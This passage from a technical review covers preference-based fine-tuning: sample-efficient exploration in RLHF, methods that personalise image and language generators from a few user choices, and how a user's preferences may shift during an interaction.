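In both live versions, the language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The plain version shows the simulated user two of them at random. The exploring version chooses among all 120 pairs using 100 extra reward heads, which are small networks that turn the main network's internal representation of a response into a score. Each head adds the output of a network with fixed random weights to that of a network trained on the user's choices. On responses similar to those already judged, training compensates for the random part, so the heads give similar scores. On unfamiliar responses, the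 random parts still make the scores differ. The extra heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

For every pair, each head predicts the probability that the user will choose one response over the other. The learner asks about the pair for which these 100 predictions vary most. If all the heads predict 50%, the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the variance is zero because the heads agree. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the user's choice will show which half is closer to the truth.

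For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing pairs at random would waste many questions on rewordings of the same answer.

An image generator could do the same for the woman with the harbour in mind by drawing 16 harbours and showing her only the two it would learn most from. However, it can only choose among the samples it happens to draw. If it draws a boat on mud once in 10,000 pictures, a set of 16 will almost never include one. SEIKO's bonus can make such pictures more common, provided that its reward model flags them as unfamiliar.

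### Keeping live training from collapsing

Asghari and colleagues found that when they trained live with earlier methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. They could avoid this by using a copy of the model saved before the collapse or by training more slowly, but both remedies gave worse results than the one they chose.

Their update compares two responses to the same prompt. It changes the probability of response Y in proportion to

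P(Y chosen over Y′) − ½ + ε,

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge". If P is 0.8 and ε is zero, the better response gets a signal of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25.

This probably helps in part because lowering the probability of a poor response doesn't determine which text becomes more likely instead. Some of the probability may go to nonsense that nobody has sampled or scored. The nudge favours text that the generator currently writes, so less probability goes to such nonsense.

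The update also includes a KL penalty that keeps the generator close to a moving average of its own recent weights rather than to the original model. Like SEIKO's second penalty, this prevents sudden changes but lets the generator move far from the original model over time.

### Ten times fewer labels

The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the fixed version reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work, on a narrower range of prompts, achieved gains of two to five times. The live version without exploration also did much better than the fixed one, so the tenfold gain doesn't come from exploration alone.

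Other differences between the regimes also contributed. The live versions tune on the pair selected for feedback and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, while the fixed version tunes on random pairs. The live versions also run a second update on 64 new prompts without collecting any feedback on them. In total, the language model generates 2,048 responses for every 64 choices. This is worthwhile if human judgements cost more than computation, as they usually do.

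The paper's most striking figure, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted both learning curves with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate over the untuned model, n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. If the curves keep this shape, one million choices with exploration would be as good as a billion without it. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so the curve for the fixed version has to hold for 5,000 times more data than anyone collected. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. A fixed reward model that never sees the tuned generator's responses might level off well before that, in which case no number of labels would let it catch up and the ratio would lose its meaning. The tenfold gain is a measurement, and it is the figure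 to rely on.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on the fixed version but was not competitive with the live version that used a reward model. SEIKO's comparison also favored using a reward model, since PPO applied directly to the measurements did worse than a fixed reward model on all three tasks. A reward model can score thousands of outputs that nobody has judged, so each label supports more training. These results count against the proposal by Sarkar's team to tune directly on a user's answers, though neither experiment tested the case where one person gives a few dozen answers.

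### Knowing which predictions to doubt

An earlier DeepMind experiment gives more direct evidence that uncertainty estimates help, because it froze the generator and varied only which samples it asked about. Dwaracherla and colleagues had a small language model write 100 responses to each prompt, and the learner chose two to show a simulated rater. At test time, the system generated 100 new responses and returned the one its reward model scored highest.

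Double Thompson sampling, the best method, picks one head of the ensemble at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then does the same with another head. It matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000 questions while asking about a tenth as many. It also clearly beat the best method that used a single reward model without uncertainty. The single model and the ensemble predicted choices on individual pairs about equally well, but the ensemble better estimated which predictions might be wrong together, and this gave it the advantage.

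The team followed one prompt for which the rater had a 57.5% probability of preferring response 1 over response 2. Both learners wrongly favoured response 2 at times. The learner with an ensemble kept testing whether response 1 was better, because its range of plausible predictions still included that possibility, and it eventually ranked the two correctly. The learner without uncertainty estimates never corrected its ranking.

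Infomax, the rule of choosing the most disputed pair, did very well at first in this experiment but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The 2026 system uses essentially the same rule, but it may waste fewer questions on poor responses because the generator that produces its candidates keeps improving. Asghari and colleagues did not include double Thompson sampling among their four regimes, so a better rule for choosing pairs may already exist.

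### Why choices can make exploration expensive

SEIKO learns from numerical measurements. Learning from choices between two outputs adds a difficulty. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace it to the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steep when two outputs are about equally good and almost flat when one is far better.

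Suppose a poor answer has a reward of 0, a good one 8 and an excellent one 9. The poor answer beats the good one about once in 2,980 comparisons and the excellent one about once in 8,100. A learner that compares every new answer with the poor one would need thousands of comparisons to tell the good answer from the excellent one. If it compared the good and excellent answers directly, the excellent one would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough.

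The number of choices needed can grow exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Chen and colleagues report that every earlier guarantee for learning from live choices had this exponential dependence, with or without an exploration bonus. This dependence matters most for questions with one correct answer, where people strongly prefer the right response to almost everything else.

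Their method, SE-POPO, avoids the problem by replacing the opponent after each of about R_max stages. Within a stage, one response comes from the generator being trained and the other from a fixed opponent, which is the original model in the first stage and the previous stage's trained generator after that. The bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating the opponent rather than a high predicted reward. Even against a weak opponent, the generator can find responses that are better by a constant amount, so after enough stages the comparisons take place on the steep part of the curve.

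The resulting guarantee needs a number of choices proportional to

d · R_max⁷ / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward and d measures the complexity of the preference model. The seventh power grows more slowly than an exponential in the long run, but it starts much higher. Setting constants aside, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) for any R_max between about 1.2 and 21. The theorem answers an open question about whether the exponential cost is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that SE-POPO needs fewer labels at ordinary reward ranges.

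The measured gains were small. Chen and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and compared the tuned model's responses with the original's. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons, XPO (an earlier method with a bonus) won 73.0%, and repeated DPO without a bonus won 72.4%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that adjusts for length, SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and repeated DPO 36.1.

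A separate test supports the argument about opponents. When both responses came from the latest generator, the win rate over the original model rose from 87.0% in the second round to 91.2% in the third. When one response always came from the original model, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed. This suggests that a system asking a person to choose between images should stop including pictures from the untuned generator once she reliably rejects them.

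### Can a learner do without a bonus?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner with a KL penalty can do without any bonus and still have cumulative regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. The learner refits the reward model after every choice and tunes on the plain estimate. SEIKO's guarantee for linear rewards allows regret to grow much faster, with √T.

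The proof relies on the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, tuning to the KL-penalised optimum can't divide any output's probability by more than exp(1/λ). The penalty thus provides some exploration. The greedy learner never entirely stops producing any output that the original generator could make, so it eventually collects enough labels to correct its mistakes.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. The regret bound contains the factor exp(1/λ), which is about 150 for λ = 0.2 and about 485 million for λ = 0.05. With a weak penalty, the guarantee still holds, but the bound is too large to be useful. This may explain why greedy retraining did so badly in the SEIKO experiments, where the team evaluated generators with λ = 0.00001.

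Wu and colleagues also have their learner compare each new response with one from the original model, a practice Chen's team argues against. The two results are compatible because the teams assume different reward ranges. With rewards between 0 and 1, even the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time, so every comparison is informative. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found that the greedy learner did about as well as more elaborate ones.

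Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains a stronger guarantee by considering only whether the reward model ranks the best response first, rather than judging the generator's whole distribution. By this measure, the greedy learner's cumulative regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Even with a fixed set of choices on the original model's responses, the error shrinks exponentially with the size of the set.

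Kang's proof assumes that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one and that the best response is better than every alternative by a clear margin. The second assumption suits a maths problem with a single correct answer, but it suits pictures much less well because a slightly different cloud makes a harbour scene neither better nor worse. Kang's bound on regret could also be very large if the best response is rare.

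### When a bonus misleads

Some bonuses have no effect on exploration. Calculating uncertainty for a large language model takes a lot of computation, so several teams instead trained the reward model to fit the choices while also making the highest achievable value of the KL-penalised objective as large as possible. They intended this bonus to raise the scores of outputs nobody had judged. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that under the usual KL penalty, the bonus does not change the tuned generator. Training can increase the bonus by adding the same number to every score, which changes neither the reward model's predicted choices nor the generator. With several other measures of divergence, the bonus favours outputs that are already common. The methods based on it had worked in practice only because their code used approximations that departed from the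 theory.

The same paper proposes a bonus that shifts probability from responses the original model often writes to rarer ones. The bonus made little difference on ordinary prompts and helped most when the original model rarely found the right answer. To test it where exploration should matter, the team removed every maths problem that a seven-billion-parameter model could solve in two attempts, leaving 12,000 for training. After training on those, DPO without a bonus solved an average of 56.9% of problems across three benchmarks with 16 attempts at each problem, and the best version with a bonus solved 62.8%.

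However, the method worked well when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main training loss, and larger values reduced performance. The bonus also rewards rare outputs, although most text that a language model rarely writes is rare because it is bad. In the maths experiment, an automatic checker rejected the wrong answers, so trying them took only computation, but with live user feedback a person would have to read them.

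Bonuses can also change a generator in unintended ways. Chen and colleagues found that SE-POPO and XPO both produced slightly longer responses than DPO. They attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, most easily by making the generator's own responses longer. They had dropped part of SE-POPO's bonus to save computation and suspect that the missing part would have counteracted the effect.

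Even a correctly designed bonus depends on good uncertainty estimates. In *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* (2020), greedy choice, which tests the molecules with the highest predicted scores, beat every method that took uncertainty into account. The paper describes this result as surprising and suggests unreliable uncertainty estimates as a possible cause. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports more mixed results. On one benchmark, even the most dependable uncertainty-based method had roughly twice the regret of greedy choice. On another, which involved the molecular property polarizability, most uncertainty-based methods did better than greedy choice. The paper recommends trying several methods and treats greedy choice as the safest single default.

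Choosing greedily is less risky in these screening tasks than in SEIKO's experiments because the molecules come from a fixed list. A bad choice wastes a test but doesn't change which molecules are available next. When a generator produces the candidates, a greedy learner can gradually stop producing the outputs whose feedback would have corrected it.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. A reward model's prediction for a protein may be uncertain because the protein differs from the measured ones in ways unrelated to its function. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) describes a search that first finds the directions in a protein model's internal representation that vary with measured fitness, then calculates uncertainty only along those directions. With this restriction, an uncertainty bonus balanced fitness and stability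 better than choosing the highest predicted fitness or using Thompson sampling. The same problem arises with an image generator. Predictions of how the woman would react to film grain or an unusual crop could be very uncertain, and questions about those could use up her patience before she is asked about the tide.

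## Adapting to one user from a small number of choices

DeepMind's exploring system needed almost 20,000 choices to match the fixed version. At ten seconds per choice, one person would need about 55 hours to make that many. The woman with the harbour in mind might make a few dozen choices, or a few hundred if she is patient, which is too few to train a conventional reward model from scratch.

Developers can use a user's few choices to change the generator's weights, with a much simpler reward model or none. They can also leave the weights frozen and use the choices to search for the picture the user wants.

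### Tuning directly on a person's answers

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind DPO to live feedback. Its method, D3PO, updates the generator directly from a person's judgements of the current generator's pictures. Yang and colleagues skip the reward model because a good one takes a large dataset, a suitable architecture and a lot of manual adjustment.

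D3PO still needs 5,000 to 10,000 answers for each task, according to Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*. At five seconds each, 5,000 answers take about seven hours. Hiranaka and colleagues wanted to get the same result from far fewer, so they tried to extract more information from each one. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, in rounds:

1. The generator draws a batch of 64 or 128 images. A person marks the good ones and picks the best of them. The rest count as bad.
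2. A small network learns an embedding, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Training places the good images closer to the best one than the bad images are.
3. Each image in the batch gets a reward equal to its similarity to the best image in this embedding.
4. DDPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, tunes a small set of added weights on these rewards.
5. The next batch starts from random noise close to the noise that produced the good images.

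Step 2 uses a triplet loss, which compares three images at a time. If S is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, the loss is

max(0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5).

The published formula swaps the two similarities, which would be correct for distances. Suppose the good image has a similarity of 0.6 to the best one and the bad image has 0.4. The loss is 0.3, and training widens the gap between the two similarities until it reaches 0.5. The resulting rewards distinguish good images that nearly match the best one from those that only just passed. They also distinguish bad images that nearly passed from those that were far off, although the person labelled both bad.

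Step 5 works because a diffusion model's starting noise influences the finished picture. About half of each new batch starts near the noise that produced the best image, and the rest starts near the noise that produced any of the good ones. If the person liked ten of 64 images, including the best, about 35 new images start near the best one's noise and about three near each of the others. On the prompt "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box", this even mix worked better than spreading the batch equally over all the good images, and better than starting every image from the best one's noise, which gave unstable results early in training.

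### What HERO achieved with a few hundred labels

For the prompt "1 hand", 11.9% of the untuned generator's pictures showed a normal hand. HERO raised this to 34.2% with 1,152 labels, and D3PO reached 33.3% with about 5,000, so HERO did as well with less than a quarter of the feedback. The one-point difference isn't meaningful, because Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's figure from the earlier paper, where different people judged which hands looked normal.

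Four other prompts were easier. For each prompt, three people each gave 512 labels in a separate run and then judged every method's results for that run. DreamBooth, an older method, tunes the generator on a few reference images, here each person's four favorites.

| Prompt | Untuned | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
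| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |

Someone who wants mountains through a train window could use a better prompt instead of giving 512 labels. HERO's advantage is much larger for the rose and the cat, where the generator has to get a number or a spatial relationship right. At five seconds per label, 512 labels take about 43 minutes, plus the time to generate and tune. That is a lot of effort for one picture but reasonable for a style someone will use for months.

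The team also tested how much the graded reward contributes. On the narcissus prompt, they replaced only HERO's reward, giving every good image 1 and every bad one 0. The success rate was 78%, compared with 91% for the full method. Rewarding similarity to the average of all the good images gave 82%. Most of the gain over the 1-or-0 reward therefore came from asking the user for a single best image in each round, which takes one extra click.

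HERO also keeps the noise that produced the images the user liked and starts new images from it. The success rates in the table therefore measure the tuned weights and the stored noise together. A user who loaded only the weights might get worse results.

### Tuning without a scorer

HERO's embedding is still a learned scorer, though a very small one. PAPA, by Sarkar and colleagues, has no learned scorer and updates a diffusion model directly from a user's live answers. They designed it for uses such as personalised recommendation, where the system doesn't know a user's preferences at first and learns them gradually.

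PAPA draws on variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is hard to compute by adjusting a simpler one until the two are close, usually as measured by KL divergence. Fine-tuning under the KL-penalised objective is a problem of this kind, since it moves the generator as close as possible to the ideal one, p*. But p* depends on the unknown reward, so information about the reward has to come from the user's answers.

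Sarkar and colleagues report that PAPA uses feedback efficiently, both when the user wants a certain class of output and when the distinctions are finer. A variant called EPAPA tunes faster and uses less computation. They have published code for handwritten digits and small fashion images, along with samples from PAPA and D3PO for comparison. If a user in such a test wants only sevens, a few answers can help a lot, because the generator makes sevens often and anyone can tell them from other digits. A photograph of a harbour can differ from the one a user wants in its light, boats, tide and viewpoint all at once, so success with digits is weak evidence that PAPA would find the right photograph.

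### Searching with the weights frozen

The simplest search selects from outputs the generator has already made. In *UserAlign*, the method from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the user compares outputs from this pool until the method finds one she likes. This is quick, but it can't find pictures outside the pool, and her choices aren't used for her next request.

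Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, use a person's choices to generate new pictures. In their example, Alice wants a picture of the street where she grew up. The picture is still not right after she has refined her prompt as far as she can. She can no longer say what to change, but she can tell when a new picture is closer to what she remembers. Their method, MultiBO, shows her four pictures per round for 50 rounds, and she picks the closest each time.

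MultiBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a way to find the maximum of a function using few measurements. Here the function f(x) is Alice's satisfaction with the picture the generator makes at setting x. MultiBO models this function with a Gaussian process. In this model, similar settings tend to give similar satisfaction, and every setting has a predicted satisfaction and a measure of uncertainty.

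For example, suppose every setting has a predicted satisfaction of 0 and a variance of 1 before any feedback. Feedback then shows that setting A has a satisfaction of exactly 1. If another setting's satisfaction has a correlation of k with A's, its prediction becomes k and its variance becomes 1 − k². A close neighbour with k = 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19. A distant setting with k = 0.1 gets a prediction of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, so its satisfaction is almost as uncertain as before.

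Alice never states her satisfaction as a number, so the system has to infer f from her choices. This version is called preferential Bayesian optimisation. If she picks one picture w out of K, the model assigns this choice the probability

P(w chosen) = exp(f(x_w)) / [exp(f(x₁)) + … + exp(f(x_K))].

With two pictures, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With four, she has a 48% chance of choosing a picture that scores 1 higher than each of the other three, and an 87% chance if it scores 3 higher. The system looks for functions that vary smoothly and make her recorded choices probable.

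She may also pick several pictures if they seem equally good or each gets something different right. Rajagopalan and colleagues model this by assuming she accepts or rejects each picture separately, given that she accepts at least one. Under that model, a picture with a score of 0 has a roughly even chance of acceptance, so the scores have a fixed zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. With four pictures she can give 15 possible answers, compared with two for a pair, so each round can convey up to 3.9 bits instead of one.

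To choose the next pictures, MultiBO calculates each setting's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best setting so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best satisfaction so far is 1. A setting certain to give 1.1 has an expected improvement of 0.1. A setting equally likely to give 0 or 2 has an expected improvement of 0.5, so it ranks higher even though its average satisfaction is lower. MultiBO then places four settings along the line between the current best and the most promising new one. It adds random changes in the directions that most affect the user's predicted satisfaction, so that the four pictures don't look too similar.

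### What the search can change

A Gaussian process would need far too many answers from the user to search over thousands of dimensions, and Stable Diffusion XL, the generator in these experiments, represents a half-finished image with about 16,000 numbers. MultiBO instead searches over distortions of the features in the generator's self-attention layers, where each part of a picture takes in information from the other parts. It shifts, scales, rotates and bends these features during the first fifth of the denoising steps and leaves the weights unchanged. A few numbers and a grid of nine control points describe the whole distortion.

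Changes to the early layers destroyed the resemblance to the starting picture, and changes to the last few had little visible effect, so the team used the middle and later layers. Searching over a 100-dimensional simplification of the half-finished image instead gave results much further from the target.

In the experiments, a person chose an existing picture as the target and guided the search toward it from a similar starting picture. Thirty volunteers, who had not guided the search, then saw the results of eight methods and picked the two closest to the target. The team ranked each method 1, 2 or 3, with 3 for any method not picked. MultiBO had an average rank of 1.31.

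Most of the competing methods tried to maximise general appeal and had no information about the target, so MultiBO's lead over them is unsurprising. Two comparisons are more informative. DEMON, which also used human choices but searched over the noise added during denoising, had an average rank of 2.67 and stopped improving after about 30 rounds. A version of MultiBO that replaced the person with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look, had an average rank of 2.36. The version guided by a person ended up closer to the target even when measured by LPIPS, at 0.55 compared with 0.59, where lower is better. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people notice differences such measures miss and switch attention between the overall scene and small details.

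Choice sets of four or six pictures worked better than pairs or sets of ten. After 50 rounds, the LPIPS distance was 0.68 with pairs, 0.55 with sets of four, 0.54 with sets of six and 0.64 with sets of ten. Sets of ten probably did worse than sets of six because people choose less reliably among so many pictures.

The results reached 0.55, still much worse than the 0.20 achieved by giving the generator direct access to the target. The team reports that the search can stall when all the pictures seem equally good or equally bad, and that some targets may need more than 50 rounds or a wider range of changes. Warping the features can move a boat or change its shape, but it seems unlikely to expose the mud if the starting picture shows high tide.

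MultiBO also searches near a picture that already resembles the target. Ji, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap Flow-Map Tree Sampling Enables Online Feedback Driven Search*, argue that most methods that don't train the model share this weakness, which is serious when nobody knows at the start where the good outputs are. Their sampler treats generation as a tree of possible paths. A single evaluation of the network can complete the path from any point in the tree, which shows where a branch leads without running every step in between. The sampler uses the feedback so far to search broadly at first and then refine the best regions. Ji and colleagues report that it substantially outperforms earlier methods on a range of search tasks. Two of the researchers, Anindya Sarkar and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, also developed PAPA, so they have worked on both tuning and search.

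### Steering a language model word by word

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, adapt a frozen language model to one user. A small neural network learns the user's reward from paired choices and influences each token as the model writes. The score of a possible next token is

the model's probability for the token + ω × the learned reward for the text so far with that token added.

If the model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.4 and "Yes" 0.3, it normally writes "Certainly". For a user who likes brevity, the learned rewards might be 0.1 and 0.3. Adding these to the probabilities with ω = 1 gives scores of 0.5 and 0.6, so the model writes "Yes".

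T-POP writes two responses to every request. For the first, it always takes the token with the highest score. For the second, it adds an uncertainty bonus to the score, which favours text that differs from the first response and from those the user has already compared. After the user picks one, T-POP retrains the network on all the choices so far.

GPT-4o played a user who preferred one of four qualities in text: creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. The learning curves cover the concise setting, where scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60. Scores then levelled off or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Raising ω to 2 or more also lowered the scores, because the model started to exploit the learned reward and wrote worse text.

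These results show how quickly a small reward model can learn a simple preference, but a user who wants concise answers can just ask for them. Across three language models and four qualities, T-POP's responses beat the ordinary model's in 94% of comparisons, and responses to prompts that named the quality beat them in about 89%. Learning from choices should have a larger advantage when the user can't name the preference, but the experiments did not test this.

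### Using what other people's choices reveal

A few answers go further if the system already knows how people's tastes tend to differ. *PIPE* models each user's reward as a weighted mix of K base types:

r(x) = λ₁r₁(x) + λ₂r₂(x) + … + λ_K r_K(x).

The type rewards come from many people's data, so a new user's choices only have to determine K weights. Suppose one type scores a bright harbour 1 point above a muted one and another does the reverse. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on these types scores the muted harbour 0.6 higher, and under the Bradley-Terry model she picks it 65% of the time. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) also fits each user's reward within a preference space shared by all users, then adjusts the noise of a frozen diffusion model to make pictures that score well.

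Like Dang and colleagues' PPD, both of these methods depend on the variety of other people's tastes. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) turns this into a mathematical condition. Users must differ enough for the data to reveal every part of the shared reward representation that affects which output is best. When they do, a learner that always tries to give each user the best output has bounded total regret.

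*Personalized and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) uses types of users to decide how to change the prompt. Its system, PASTA, leaves the image generator frozen. At each turn, a language model proposes 25 extended versions of the user's prompt, so a user who can't describe what she wants can still benefit from a better description. A trained selector then chooses four of these versions. The user sees four pictures for each and picks the set she prefers, without seeing the prompts. The session lasts five turns.

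The team trained the selector on records of whole sessions. They collected some from paid raters and generated more than 30,000 others with eight types of simulated users, fitted to human choices. Real raters then judged whether the pictures improved from turn to turn. A selector trained only on simulated sessions did slightly worse than the untrained language model. One trained on real sessions did better, and one trained on both did best.

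### What lasts after the session

Changing the weights can carry a preference over to new prompts. In HERO's experiments with the mountain prompt, one person preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. When given a prompt about a hiker on a hill, the first person's tuned generator drew green scenery and the second's drew snow. In another test, HERO tuned the generator to avoid nudity on one suggestive prompt, and the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

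In both tests the team also reused the liked noise, which may account for some of the transfer, and the new prompts were closely related to the old ones. Tuned weights affect every picture the generator makes, and a person who asked for snowy mountains may not want snow in her next beach scene.

A frozen generator avoids this problem. If Alice doesn't like MultiBO's results, the original generator is still available, and the system could delete a mistaken click and recompute its predictions from the rest. With HERO, a poor choice of "best" image affects the reward for the whole round and the starting noise for about half of the next one. A developer can undo HERO's changes by removing the small set of weights it adds, but this discards everything the person taught the generator along with her last mistake.

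| Method | What changes | Feedback in the experiments | What the system can reuse for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | generator's weights | about 5,000 labels for hands | tuned generator |
| HERO | added weights and starting noise | 512 or 1,152 labels | tuned generator and liked noise |
| MultiBO | attention features | 50 choices among four pictures | settings for that picture |
| T-POP | choice of each token | best results after 40 to 60 choices | small reward model |
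| PASTA | prompt | five choices among four sets | choices from that session |

T-POP shows that a user's lasting preferences can be stored outside the generator, in a small reward model. Once the user has answered enough questions, the system freezes this reward model and uses it for later requests without asking more. Each user needs her own reward model, but everyone shares the same language model. Qu and colleagues argue that tuning a separate language model for every user is too slow to help someone new. Unlike tuned weights, though, the reward model adds computation each time the language model generates text.

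For a single picture, searching with frozen weights seems better because it needs no training and only about a tenth as many answers as HERO's easier tasks. If someone will make hundreds of related pictures, 43 minutes of labelling could easily be worthwhile, provided the same preference applies to all of them.

Further feedback may also help very little. *PREFER* (2026) tested live adaptation for personalised summaries of reviews. Over 100 rounds of simulated feedback, a system that kept learning received average feedback only 0.0016 higher than one that never updated. Both started from an estimate of the user's preferences based on earlier data, which probably left little to learn. Live feedback should help more when the system starts with no information about the user.

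### Is a reward model still worth having?

Asghari and colleagues found that updating a language model directly from a user's choices worked much less well than learning a reward model from them. Their direct method still improved on the fixed version of the model, so their finding is compatible with D3PO and PAPA, which both improve a generator without a reward model. This leaves open whether D3PO and PAPA would have made better use of the same answers with one.

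HERO's results suggest that learning a reward from the user's labels helps even when there are few of them. Direct tuning on 512 plain labels worked, raising the success rate on the narcissus prompt from 40% to 78%, but using a learned embedding to turn the labels into graded rewards raised it to 91%. Hiranaka and colleagues describe HERO as avoiding a reward model, but they mean a large one that needs more than 100,000 training examples, and their embedding serves part of the same purpose. The comparison with D3PO also favors a learned reward, but it is weaker evidence because HERO also reused the noise behind images the user liked.

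HERO's embedding scores only the images the person has just labelled, ranking them more finely than the labels alone, while DeepMind's reward model also scores responses that no one has judged. DeepMind's system also had to apply what it learned from one prompt to all the others. HERO uses all its labels on a single prompt, where the generator can learn a lot even from simple rewards.

The methods that search with frozen weights are more directly consistent with DeepMind's finding. MultiBO's Gaussian process and T-POP's small network both predict what the user will prefer, so both are reward models. About 50 choices are enough for them because MultiBO learns about only a few settings and T-POP's simulated users had simple tastes. With so few choices, the size of the reward model and the range of outputs it has to cover probably matter more than whether a method has one.

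A generator trained without a separate reward model can still serve as one. *SAIL* (2026) describes methods that use the reward implied by a DPO-tuned generator to label new pairs of outputs without asking anyone, then train the generator further on those labels. This produces more training data from a small number of human answers, but if the generator has learned the wrong preferences from those answers, its new labels will repeat the mistake.

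PAPA remains the most interesting challenge to DeepMind's result because it targets a case that Asghari's experiment left out, in which a single user gives a limited number of answers. The comparison with D3PO doesn't show how PAPA compares with a reward model, since neither method has one. A direct test would give PAPA and a small reward model the same 50 answers from one person, on pictures as varied as photographs of harbours.

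## When the user's aims change during the interaction

The methods for adapting to one user all treat that user's answers as evidence about a single target. MultiBO, for example, fits one satisfaction function to all 50 of a person's choices, so it assumes that the first and the last reflect the same taste. That works if the person had a fixed target from the start, but people also change their minds, sometimes because of the outputs they see.

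Suppose a designer asks for minimal logos. In each round the generator shows her one minimal logo and one ornate one. She picks the minimal logo in the first five rounds and the ornate logo in the next five. The system now has to decide what to draw in round 11.

### Four explanations for the same ten choices

Her switch could be noise, since people click carelessly and two logos may be almost equally good. But noise explains one stray choice better than it explains five ornate picks in a row. If she had a steady 80% chance of picking the minimal logo, a run like that would happen only about once in 3,000 tries. Even if she were indifferent, the chance would be only about 3%.

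She may have discovered a taste she already had. Perhaps she asked for "minimal" because every ornate logo she knew was badly drawn, and seeing good ones made her realize she had wanted an ornate logo. Or she may have changed her mind, perhaps because she saw three rivals' minimal logos and no longer wants to look like them.

Finally, the generator could have influenced her. Perhaps it happens to draw ornate logos better, or she grew used to them because one appeared in every round. Had she seen a different series of logos, she would still want a minimal one.

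| Explanation | Her early answers were | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | as reliable as the late ones | repeat some early pairs and see whether her answers vary without a trend |
| Discovery | mistaken | start similar designers with good ornate logos and see whether they pick them at once |
| Change of mind | right at the time | ask her what happened |
| Influence | right, and perhaps still the better guide | give similar designers different series of logos and see whether they end up with different tastes |

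The ten choices aren't enough to distinguish between the last three explanations, which differ in what she would have chosen if she had seen other logos or eaten a different lunch. A company with thousands of users could vary the series of logos at random and measure its average influence on their choices, but it still wouldn't know which explanation or combination of explanations is true of this designer.

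### Evidence that asking shapes the answer

Many psychologists doubt that people always have settled preferences to uncover. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. The main evidence is preference reversal, in which people in experiments quite often choose the gamble they value less (Braga 2003, *Preference Reversal*). For example, someone might choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, then name a higher price for the large one.

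Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should rank the gambles the same way whether they choose between them or price them. In their later edited book, *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people sometimes build a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. If so, a reward model fitted to a designer's ratings could rank the same logos differently from one fitted to her choices, and more data of either kind would not settle which ranking reflects her preferences.

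Some economists interpret the same experiments differently. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, examine the view that the anomalies are errors in what people state and don't contradict standard theory. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, develop a mathematical theory in which people must learn their own tastes through experience, which could explain why their choices reverse and fluctuate. In that theory, the designer's late answers are better than her early ones because she has seen more logos.

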